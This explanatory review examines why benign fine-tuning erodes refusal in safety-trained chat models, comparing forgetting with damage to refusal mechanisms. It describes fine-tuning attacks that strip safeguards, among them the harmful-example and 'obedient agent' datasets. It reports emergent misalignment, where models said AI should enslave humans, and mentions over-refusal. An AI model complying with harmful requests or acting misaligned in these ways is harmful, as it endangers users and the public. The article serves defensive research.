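# Does fine-tuning make language models forget their safety training, or break a specific internal mechanism?

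## What fine-tuning does to a model trained to refuse

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Customers often train these models further on their own data for a particular job. This further training, called fine-tuning, can weaken the refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Researchers have offered two main explanations. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old ability as it learns something new. The other is that fine-tuning damages a specific structure inside the model that produces refusals.

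*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) gives a small example of the effect. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, for instructions on robbing a bank, and it refused in one sentence. They then trained it briefly on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and asked again. This time the model began to set out a plan. Another copy, given the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, still refused. Nothing in either dataset suggests that robbing banks is acceptable.

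### Training, and training again

Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to better predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but doesn't consistently help with requests or decline them. In safety training, developers teach it to decline harmful requests by training it on conversations in which an assistant does so. They usually follow this with preference training, which teaches the model to favour answers that people or other models rated higher. Meta used both steps for Llama 3.1. Researchers call a safety-trained model "aligned" or "safety-aligned", though "aligned" has a broader meaning in most writing about AI.

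Fine-tuning then changes the weights once more. Each training example consists of a system prompt $s$ (standing instructions to the model), a user message $u$ and a target answer $a$. If $\theta$ stands for the aligned model's weights, fine-tuning looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes the target answers as probable as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

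When the data are benign, no term in this sum involves a harmful request, so the sum does not constrain how the weight changes affect the model's behaviour on such requests.

In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. A very common alternative, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains far fewer numbers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to avoid storing a full new copy of a large model for every task. It keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is identical to the aligned model when training begins.

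Since $W_0$ never changes, anyone who keeps the additions separate can remove them to recover the aligned model. But LoRA can still weaken refusal, because the fine-tuned model answers with the sum of $W_0$ and the additions, which can behave quite differently from $W_0$ alone. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests in Cao and colleagues' tests. After LoRA training on Alpaca or either of two similar instruction datasets, it complied with 34% to 59%. Full fine-tuning on the same datasets raised compliance further, to between 53.5% and 84.4%.

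### Scoring refusals

Each of these percentages is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. The term comes from security research, but it is also used when a customer fine-tunes a model on harmless data and intends no attack.

Researchers have to decide which answers count as compliance. A crude method is to search each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used such a list but noted that an answer without a stock phrase may still be incoherent or harmless. They therefore also had a second language model classify each answer as safe or unsafe. Most recent work relies on a judge model like this. The judge that Cao and colleagues used receives the request and the answer, and returns one of four labels: refusal,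 deflection (such as a lecture or a safe variant of what the user wanted), compliance or incoherent text. Their rate counts only compliance, which includes partial help and help with disclaimers.

Two judge models from different families labelled each answer as compliant or not. They agreed on 98.7% of answers from the LoRA experiments and 93.3% of those from full fine-tuning, which were less fluent. No human labelled the answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between models. Rates from different papers are also hard to compare, because one judge may count any partial help as compliance while another counts only the worst answers.

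A low ASR is not enough to show that a model behaves well, since a model that refused everything would score zero. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal by counting how many harmless requests the model refuses. This test works best with requests that look dangerous at a glance. XSTest, a standard test set, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them, and OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests written to look harmful. In one extreme case, Arditi and colleagues altered the internal state of Google's Gemma 7B to make it refuse, and it declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous.

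### The 2023 experiments

The effect came to wide attention in October 2023. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to modify, and OpenAI had just begun letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on its servers. Both companies had put great effort into training their models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) asked whether the models would still refuse after users fine-tuned them.

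They wrote a test of 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. They gave GPT-4 the policy, the instruction, the answer and a scoring guide, and it scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5, a strict form of ASR. For each dataset, they used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning, so a change in the rate reflects the training and not the prompt.

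The experiments used three kinds of data. The openly harmful examples paired harmful instructions with compliant answers. A second set of ten examples contained no harmful text, but trained the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to begin its answers by agreeing. The benign data came from the public datasets Alpaca, Dolly (which is similar to Alpaca), and LLaVA-Instruct, which is for training models to discuss images.

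| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

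*Harmfulness rates from Qi and colleagues. The harmful examples ran for five passes through the data, the "obedient agent" examples for ten, and the benign datasets for one.*

A harmful run with ten examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took only five weight updates on Llama 2. Forgetting isn't needed to explain why these models answer harmful requests, since they were trained to do so. The benign runs are harder to explain. They did less damage, but the damage appeared in every combination of model and dataset that the team tried.

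On Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more, while extra passes through the data did not reliably weaken it further. In both models, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals. The fine-tuned models remained capable at ordinary tasks and did slightly better than before on a few.

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes for the benign case but tested neither. The first was catastrophic forgetting of the safety training. The second was a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Safety training strikes a balance between answering people and refusing them, and a dataset in which the assistant always answers pushes the model toward answering. The content of the data would then matter a good deal, because the examples reward compliance. This explanation doesn't identify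 what breaks inside the model. Researchers developed the idea of a damaged internal mechanism later, as they learned to find the internal states associated with refusal.

The problem persists in newer models. In the 2026 experiments, LoRA training on Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points in all 21 runs, three on each of seven chat models. Training on GSM8K did so in only one of the seven models.

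### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, long before chat models existed. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their experiment. They taught a small neural network the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it answered all of them correctly, then taught it the 17 that involve adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums had dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero.

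Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many abilities. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a network abruptly losing task A because training on task B changes weights that were important for A.

Forgetting can happen even in a network with just two weights. Let its output be $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Task A asks for the output 2 when the input is (1, 1), and the weights (1, 1) solve it. Task B asks for the output 3 when the input is (1, 0). Training on B alone raises $w_1$ from 1 to 3 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because $w_2$ has no influence on that input. The network now solves B, but its output on A is 4 instead of 2. The weights (3, −1) would solve both tasks, but training on B alone can't reach them because it never changes $w_2$. If the training had also included examples of A,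 the error on A would have pulled $w_2$ down to −1. This is why mixing the tasks during training, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues note, prevents forgetting.

For refusal, task A is declining harmful requests and task B is whatever the customer's data teach. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning this way in *Unforgotten Safety* and attribute the loss of safety to forgetting. They qualify this for data that contain harmful examples, because training on those examples also contradicts the earlier safety training. Benign data are therefore better for studying forgetting by itself.

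A network that scores zero on its old task may still retain some of what it learned. Researchers in the 1990s also measured how long a network took to relearn its old task. Often it recovered very quickly, which means that much of the old learning was still in the weights. French reports that the loss went deeper in other cases. "Forgetting" can therefore mean anything from an ability no longer showing in behaviour to the erasure of the information behind it, and a test of behaviour alone can give the same score across that range.

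### Looking inside the model

Telling these conditions apart means examining the model's internal states. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which process text as a row of tokens and carry a long list of numbers, a vector, at each position. This vector is the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token itself, and every layer adds something to it:

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

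The attention part brings in information from the same position and earlier ones. The MLP part, a small network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Two token positions matter most for refusal. The first is the request token, the last token of the user's message and the earliest position where the model can use the entire request. Chat software then adds a few formatting tokens to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The second position is the last of these, the template token (a line break in Llama 3.1). There the model computes the first word of its answer, which often commits it to refusing or helping.

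The residual stream is a vector with thousands of dimensions, so researchers can look for the direction along which two groups of requests differ. They usually average the vectors for many harmful requests, average those for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. If the harmful average were (4, 1) and the harmless average (1, 1), the difference would be (3, 0), and a request's first coordinate would show which group it resembled. Arditi and colleagues computed such differences at the template tokens and selected the one with the most control over refusal as the "refusal direction". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes refusal directions by the same subtraction, but finds one for each kind of refusal it tests. A related tool is the frozen probe, a classifier trained to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the aligned model's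 vectors and then applied to the fine-tuned model's vectors without retraining.

These measurements are useful in practice because, as Cao and colleagues point out, two different conditions can produce the same refusal rate. In one, the model's states no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In the other, called a routing failure, they still do, but the distinction no longer leads to a refusal. Suppose a company that fine-tunes models for customers sees one model's ASR rise from 1% to 40%. If the distinction is gone, the company has to teach it again, or prevent its loss by mixing refusal examples into the customer's data, a method called replay. If the distinction remains, the company could try to repair only the step that turns it into a refusal. The company could also read the surviving signal at the request token and block harmful requests before the model answers.

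## The rival explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for the loss of refusal, and some of them can be true together. The explanations differ on what fine-tuning changes inside the model, so they predict different findings when researchers look there.

### Lost knowledge and lost access

The simplest explanation, erasure, is that benign fine-tuning overwrites the information behind refusal, so the model can no longer tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Few researchers defend this outright. Alssum and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, but that term also covers milder losses. Roh and colleagues (2026), cited by Cao and colleagues, are more explicit. They asserted that benign fine-tuning overwrites a text model's ability to detect harmful content as well as its ability to refuse it, though they found that audio language models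 still detected harmful content and only stopped refusing it.

Forgetting can also mean lost access, where the ability is still in the weights but the model no longer uses it when it should. In Cao and colleagues' summary, Kotha and colleagues (2024) concluded that forgetting from fine-tuning in general often leaves a capability in place and changes how the model uses it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call this loss of access "spurious forgetting". They divide task performance into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", which here means the ability to apply that knowledge to the task, not safety alignment.

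Their clearest evidence comes from a model they trained from scratch on facts about 100,000 fictional people. They taught it to answer questions about those people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps of the new training, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, they retrained saved copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining contained none of the answers to the test questions, so correct answers had to come from facts still in the weights. After retraining, accuracy was close to 100% for copies saved during the first 150 steps and 96% for the copy saved at the end of the new training.

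The same team repeated the "obedient agent" attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model's safety score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 100% to 0%, and training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with fictional people, because the ten examples teach the missing behaviour directly. A model that had learned to refuse everything would also score near 100% on a test that contains only harmful requests.

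Sun, Yang and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by leaving the weights unchanged. They restored performance on old tasks by giving the model part of a correct line of reasoning, or by adding meaningless text to the end of the instruction. The model must still have had the skill, because meaningless text cannot teach it.

### Damage to the machinery of refusal

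Two other explanations concern refusal in particular. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, start from the idea that refusal depends on a cone in the residual stream. If $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are directions that promote refusal, the cone contains every combination of them with weights of zero or more:

$$C = \Big\{ \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j b_j \;:\; \alpha_j \ge 0 \Big\}$$

They argue that fine-tuning damages this structure in three ways: harmful requests activate it less strongly, the cone moves and changes shape, and the training updates act along its directions. After measuring all three, they conclude that "generic catastrophic forgetting alone" does not adequately explain the loss of safety.

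The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The model had trained on ten harmful examples, which push directly against refusal, so the result may not carry over to benign data. The main analysis also doesn't track an unrelated direction for comparison. If fine-tuning moved every direction in the model by a similar amount, the refusal cone would move too, so its movement alone doesn't show that fine-tuning affects refusal specifically.

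In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for a routing failure instead. They think pretraining gives a model representations of harmful content, safety training adds a path from those representations to refusal, and benign fine-tuning disrupts that path near the model's output. They rely partly on Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the weights, and partly on how easily refusal returns. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%.

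Routing failure and lost access are similar explanations. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) almost merges them by describing spurious forgetting as intact representations with a disrupted link to the output layer, and it uses this to explain why fine-tuning attacks work. But lost access could affect any ability, whereas routing failure is a break in one specific step. Their supporters also place the damage at opposite ends of the network. Zheng and colleagues trace it mainly to the bottom layers, including the one that turns tokens into vectors, and Guo and colleagues trace it to the MLPs in the last layers.

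### Learning something new

Fine-tuning might also add a tendency instead of removing one. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws with no warning about them. On a chosen set of ordinary questions, the new model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time. The original model never did. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code.

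This failure differs from the loss of refusal. The models trained on insecure code mostly still refused openly harmful requests, while other models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. A model can therefore have a low ASR and still misbehave seriously in other ways.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that emergent misalignment is also a loss of earlier training, in which fine-tuning on insecure code erodes what instruction training added and the pretrained model's behaviour returns. The evidence comes from comparing a pretrained Qwen coding model, its instruction-trained version, and a misaligned version made by fine-tuning the instruction-trained one on insecure code. The pretrained and misaligned versions gave similar probabilities to an answer that expressed a wish for the power to kill dangerous people, while the instruction-trained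 version gave it a much lower probability. Giordani then defined an "alignment direction" as the difference between the average activations of the pretrained and instruction-trained models. Along this direction, the misaligned model stayed close to the instruction-trained one in the early layers and moved toward the pretrained one in the deeper layers.

Erosion predicts that pattern, but a model's position on a line between two others shows only which one it resembles more, not whether it has also gained something that neither had. Betley and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen model directly on insecure code, with no instruction training in between, and it gave misaligned answers at a high rate. Copies trained on secure code did not. The rate is uncertain because the model answered everything in code, and an insecure program can be hard to tell from a malicious answer. Still, the model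 had no safety training to lose, so erosion cannot be the whole explanation.

Fine-tuning may strengthen harmful tendencies and weaken protective ones at the same time. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open models before and after misalignment training. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. The training strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Steering an aligned model with individual features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. According to the leading account of emergent misalignment, models acquire these persona features in pretraining, so fine-tuning mainly strengthens existing features.

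### The predictions side by side

Some entries in the table come from the works above, and others follow from the explanations themselves. A "control direction" tracks a property unrelated to harm, such as the length of the request.

| Explanation | Loss compared with other skills | Can a probe still read harmfulness? | Refusal directions compared with control directions | Recovery | Data that do damage |
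|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Similar for skills of similar age and strength | Much less, even at the request token | No special movement | Slow, like teaching from scratch | Any data that change shared weights, with more damage from more training |
| Lost access | Similar, and often sudden | Yes | No special movement | Fast, sometimes from a changed prompt alone | Data that pull the model toward a different kind of task |
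| Damaged refusal structure | Greater for refusal | Uncertain | Refusal directions move more | Fast if the structure has only shifted, slower if it has lost its shape | Data whose updates act along refusal directions |
| Routing failure | Greater for refusal if its path is unusually fragile | Yes at the request token, less clearly at the template token | Refusal directions change more near the output | Fast | Data that change how answers begin |
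| New behaviour | Refusal may survive while other conduct worsens | Yes | Other directions, such as persona features, grow stronger | Depends on how easily training suppresses the new behaviour | Data that imply bad intent or reward constant compliance |

The harmfulness column gives the cleanest test of erasure. Cao and colleagues predict that if fine-tuning erases the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, a frozen probe should become worse at separating them at the request token, especially in the models whose refusals weakened most. If the probe still works there, that is evidence against erasure, but all four other explanations remain possible.

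Measurements of refusal directions need a baseline. Cao and colleagues froze a second probe, which detected whether a request was longer than usual for its class, and applied it to the same fine-tuned models. At the template token, this probe lost some of its separation in every model, keeping a median of 72% in those that still refused and 58% in those whose refusals had weakened. Fine-tuning evidently disturbs that position in general, so a change in a refusal direction is evidence of damage specific to refusal only if it is larger than this.

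Speed of recovery separates the explanations least well. Several of them predict a fast return, and a short stock refusal may be quick to teach even to a model that has completely lost it. A fair test would compare the fine-tuned model's speed with that of a model that never had safety training. The choice of repair data can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples. The researchers later traced most of the effect to a difference in response length. When they matched the lengths and kept the content the same, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

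Emergent misalignment in its usual form depends on training examples that imply bad intent, so it cannot explain why fine-tuning on benign data weakens safety. A milder version could explain this if examples like Alpaca's teach the model a general habit of complying, as Qi and colleagues suggested.

### What happens inside a network when it forgets

Forgetting is an outcome, and damaged geometry is one possible cause of it. Every case of forgetting must have some cause inside the network, so finding the damage does not rule out forgetting. Researchers also use the word "forgetting" broadly. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) treats even emergent misalignment as a form of catastrophic forgetting. Guo and colleagues argue for a routing failure after 100 benign examples but use catastrophic forgetting to explain what happens after 5,000.

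Research on ordinary forgetting already distinguishes a lost representation from a lost readout. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, treat each feature as a vector $\phi_i$ in a layer, which later layers must read. A feature is easier to read when it overlaps less with the others, and they measure this as its capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^\top \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i^\top \phi_j)^2}$$

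Suppose a layer holds two features, $\phi_1 = (2, 0)$ and $\phi_2 = (1, 1)$, and later layers read the first feature from the first coordinate. The first feature's capacity is $16/(16+4) = 0.8$. If training rotates $\phi_1$ to $(0, 2)$, its capacity is still 0.8, but the later layers now read zero. The feature is intact but has moved to the second coordinate, so retraining the readout would fix the problem. If training instead shrinks $\phi_1$ to $(0.5, 0)$, its capacity drops to 0.2 and interference from the other feature overwhelms it. Masip and colleagues call this fading, and later layers cannot undo it.

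A routing failure looks a lot like the rotated feature, which is a recognised kind of forgetting. A model may therefore have forgotten its safety training even if it still represents harm.

Both kinds of loss occur in practice. Cao and colleagues cite work by Merchant and colleagues (2020) on BERT, an earlier language model, which found that fine-tuning on a task changed mostly the upper layers and left the model's linguistic information readable. Masip and colleagues studied a small image-recognition transformer that had learned ten kinds of object, two at a time. For each old task, they built a new readout from the model's final features. If misreading had been the only problem, accuracy should have recovered. It did for the first task but only marginally for the others, which suggests that, unlike in BERT, fading caused most of the loss. They regard this experiment as preliminary.

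Two 2026 studies cited by Cao and colleagues report that harmfulness is already readable in pretrained models, before any safety training. If so, safety training mainly linked an existing distinction between harmful and harmless requests to refusal. A fine-tuned model that recognises a harmful request but answers it anyway may therefore have lost most of what safety training taught it.

Ordinary forgetting may also involve damage to particular parts of a network. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and looked for its circuit, the set of attention heads that accounted for its answers. Attention heads are units that work in parallel in the attention part of each layer. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written answers, the new circuit contained about 52% of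 the original heads. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own answers are correct, it contained about 68%. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its earlier abilities.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The original circuit contained about half of the model's heads, and the one found after supervised fine-tuning contained 46% of them. A random choice of that many heads would include about 46% of the original circuit, not far below the 52% observed. Either supervised fine-tuning rearranged the circuit almost completely, or the search method does not reliably pick the same heads twice. Running the search again on the unchanged model would help show which. The reinforcement learning also started from the supervised model, so the experiment did not compare two independent treatments. The circuits were for chemistry questions,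 which were part of the new task, so they provide little direct evidence about the abilities the model lost.

### What "targeted" has to mean

Forgetting can itself damage specific structures, so locating the damage is not enough to show that fine-tuning affects safety in a special way. Fine-tuning is "targeted" at safety, in a testable sense, if it degrades safety more than the same fine-tuning degrades a control skill that is similarly difficult and was learned at about the same time, with a similar amount of training.

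The losses also have to be on the same scale. If a model scores $b$ on a skill before fine-tuning and $a$ afterwards, and a model that never learned the skill would score $c$, the share lost is

$$L = \frac{b - a}{b - c}$$

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 70% to 55%, while refusal of harmful requests falls from 99% to 60%. Guessing scores 25% on the test, so the model has lost a third of its accuracy above chance. If a model without safety training refuses 10% of the requests, it has lost 44% of the refusal that safety training added. Refusal has still declined more, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw drops of 15 and 39 points, which make refusal look more than twice as fragile.

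Each matching condition rules out another possible reason for a gap. Safety training comes late, and a network may lose its newest skills first, whether or not they involve safety. It also uses far less text than pretraining, where the model learns most of its general knowledge. Difficulty matters because when a model is barely good enough at a skill, a small change in its weights can make many of its right answers wrong. Refusal may be vulnerable in this way because the first few words often determine the rest of the answer.

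Guo and colleagues come close to such a design. They trained some copies of a model on refusals and others on science questions or news, then fine-tuned all of them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. However, the skills being compared were poorly matched in age. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already answered 92.6% of the science questions correctly before its extra training, and 90.9% afterwards, so that training did not teach it the skill. A better control would be a harmless habit that the model learns alongside refusal from the same number of examples, such as answering every cooking question with one fixed sentence. If benign fine-tuning removed that habit as readily as it removed refusal, the damage might still be localized inside the model, but it would not be specific to safety.

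## Comparing the loss of refusal with the loss of other abilities

To test whether benign fine-tuning weakens refusal more than other abilities, researchers can fine-tune a model once, then measure refusal and several unrelated skills in the same saved copy of its weights, so that all the measurements reflect the same weight changes. If refusal falls much further than the other skills, either it is more fragile or the new data train the model against it more directly.

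Guo and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. Both complied with 6% to 7% of the 330 harmful instructions in Qi and colleagues' test, so the team also gave two copies of each model more safety training. The Align-256 copies trained on 256 safety examples, and the Align-10k copies trained on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals that GPT-4o wrote. All four copies then had an ASR of 0%.

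The team then fine-tuned the models on benign data. In the main experiment, they let every weight change and made five passes through 100 Alpaca examples in batches of 20, for a total of only 25 weight updates. They used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers to harmful requests, and MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, to measure general knowledge. They also used ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages.

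| Model | Fine-tuning on Alpaca | ASR | MMLU score | Share of above-chance MMLU score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | Full, 100 examples | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6 → 55.0 | 31% |
| Llama, Align-256 | Full, 100 examples | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5 → 52.5 | 34% |
| Llama, Align-10k | Full, 100 examples | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1 → 47.2 | 42% |
| Qwen, Align-256 | Full, 100 examples | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0 → 70.9 | 6% |
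| Qwen, Align-10k | Full, 100 examples | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7 → 68.7 | 10% |
| Llama, Align-256 | LoRA, 100 examples | 0% → 24.5% | 66.5 → 67.5 | None |
| Llama, Align-10k | LoRA, 5,000 examples | 0% → 31.2% | 63.1 → 63.2 | None |
| Llama, Align-256 | Full, 5,000 examples | 0% → 74.8% | 66.5 → 30.6 | 87% |
| Qwen, Align-256 | Full, 5,000 examples | 0% → 69.4% | 74.0 → 49.3 | 50% |

*Selected results from Guo and colleagues, averaged over two training runs. The last column is calculated from their scores.*

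### Putting the losses on one scale

Llama lost more knowledge than the raw scores suggest, because a model that guesses scores 25% on MMLU. The Align-256 copy began 41.5 points above chance and lost 14 of them, or 34%. By the same calculation, it lost 22% of its above-chance score on ARC-Easy and 33% on BoolQ, where chance is 50%. Refusal still fell much further. The copy went from refusing every request to complying with 85.7% of them, and the loss is larger still if a model without safety training would refuse some of them.

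Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. That description fits Qwen, which lost 6% of its above-chance MMLU score while its ASR rose to 72.4%, but not Llama. Llama's Align-10k copy lost about 60% on refusal and 42% on MMLU, a modest gap given how much the two skills otherwise differ.

Llama's score on the science questions, from the SciQ dataset, fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, a loss of about 20% of its margin above chance. This drop was in the copy trained on those questions instead of refusals, so it doesn't show what the Align-256 copy lost.

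The LoRA runs give cleaner evidence. After LoRA training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama's Align-10k copy complied with 31.2% of harmful requests, yet it scored slightly higher than before on MMLU, ARC-Easy and BoolQ, so general forgetting can't explain its compliance. The effect did not appear in every model. With only 100 examples, LoRA noticeably raised the attack success rate in the two stricter Llama copies, but the original Llama's rate fell from 6.2% to 2.4% and no Qwen model's rate rose above 5%.

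Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples caused general forgetting. Llama's MMLU scores fell to between 28% and 31%, close to guessing, and Qwen lost about half of its margin above chance. In most of these models, the ASR was no higher than after 100 examples, so refusal had already collapsed while the models still had much of their general knowledge. As with refusal, however, a low exam score may reflect lost access to knowledge rather than loss of the knowledge itself.

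### Comparing skills of the same age

The abilities MMLU tests and refusal were learned at quite different times, but one of Guo and colleagues' controls offers a closer match. Their news training raised Qwen's score on questions about the articles from 32.1 to 39.4. The score measures how closely the model's answers match the reference answers. After training on the same 100 Alpaca examples, Qwen scored 37.9, so it lost about a fifth of what it had just learned. Refusal, which had also been trained recently in the stricter Qwen copies, fell far more. This is the best evidence in the study that recency alone doesn't explain why refusal is lost more than other abilities, but it comes from one model. Llama had gained only 1.6 points from the news training and then lost 6.4, so its result is weak evidence about how well new knowledge lasts.

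Two further safety tests suggest that fine-tuning may mostly have undone the newest safety training. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, the extra training for Align-10k raised the share of safe answers from 44.8% to 90.5%, and fine-tuning on 100 benign examples lowered it to 47.0%, erasing 95% of the gain. On WildChat, the safety score rose from 16.0 to 64.2 and then fell to 27.0, a loss of 77% of the gain. But on the 330 harmful instructions, the Align-10k copies of both models ended up complying far more often than the original chat models had. By that measure, the damage also reached the developers' own safety training, so a single test isn't enough to judge how deep the loss went.

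### Refusals and exam answers fail differently

An ASR measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, but not how large a change it took to make the model comply. Suppose a model's preference for refusing follows a bell curve across harmful requests, with an average of 2 units and a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses whenever the preference is above zero. It then refuses about 98% of the requests. If fine-tuning moves every preference 3 units toward compliance, the model refuses only 16%. Had the average preference started at 5, the same change would have left the refusal rate at 98%.

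Every answer in Alpaca is meant to be helpful, so fine-tuning on it pushes the model toward helpful openings. That single shift can affect responses to all harmful requests together. MMLU questions have different correct answers, and Alpaca does little to make the model favour one option letter over another, so its effects are less likely to add up across questions. Refusal could therefore fall further than knowledge even if its mechanism is not unusually fragile.

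In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a training run that shows a similar pattern. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly and tracked how far its weights moved in a "danger direction", the change in weights that training on harmful answers produces. Most of the movement came early, when the weights moved 6.0 units in this direction but a safety score assigned by a second model fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The weights then moved more slowly, while the score fell to below 1.0.

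It is less certain whether the direction itself represents danger. Wang and colleagues obtained it by training a model to imitate written answers, and they trained on Dolly the same way. Their "safety direction", along which the weights hardly moved, came from preference training. Part of the drift may therefore reflect the shared training method. A third direction, obtained by imitation training on unrelated harmless data, would help separate the effect of the method from any effect of danger.

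A better comparison would use graded measurements of both refusal and exam performance, such as the probabilities the model assigns to a refusal and to the correct exam answer. It would also test for over-refusal, because after training on 10,000 refusals, part of a model's perfect starting score may come from a general tendency to refuse.

### How the setup changes the result

In some experiments, fine-tuning weakens other abilities but leaves refusal largely intact. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples as a baseline. The model's score on MT-Bench, where a judge model rates the quality of answers from 1 to 10, fell from 5.40 to 3.61. Its average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed, going from 1.18 to 1.13.

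He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, also trained that model on 100 random Alpaca examples, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes that Guo and colleagues later used on Llama 3.1. The ASR averaged 13.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. Guo and colleagues reported 76.2% after training the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random examples. The two studies used different models, harmful requests and judges, and no experiment shows how much each difference contributes to the gap.

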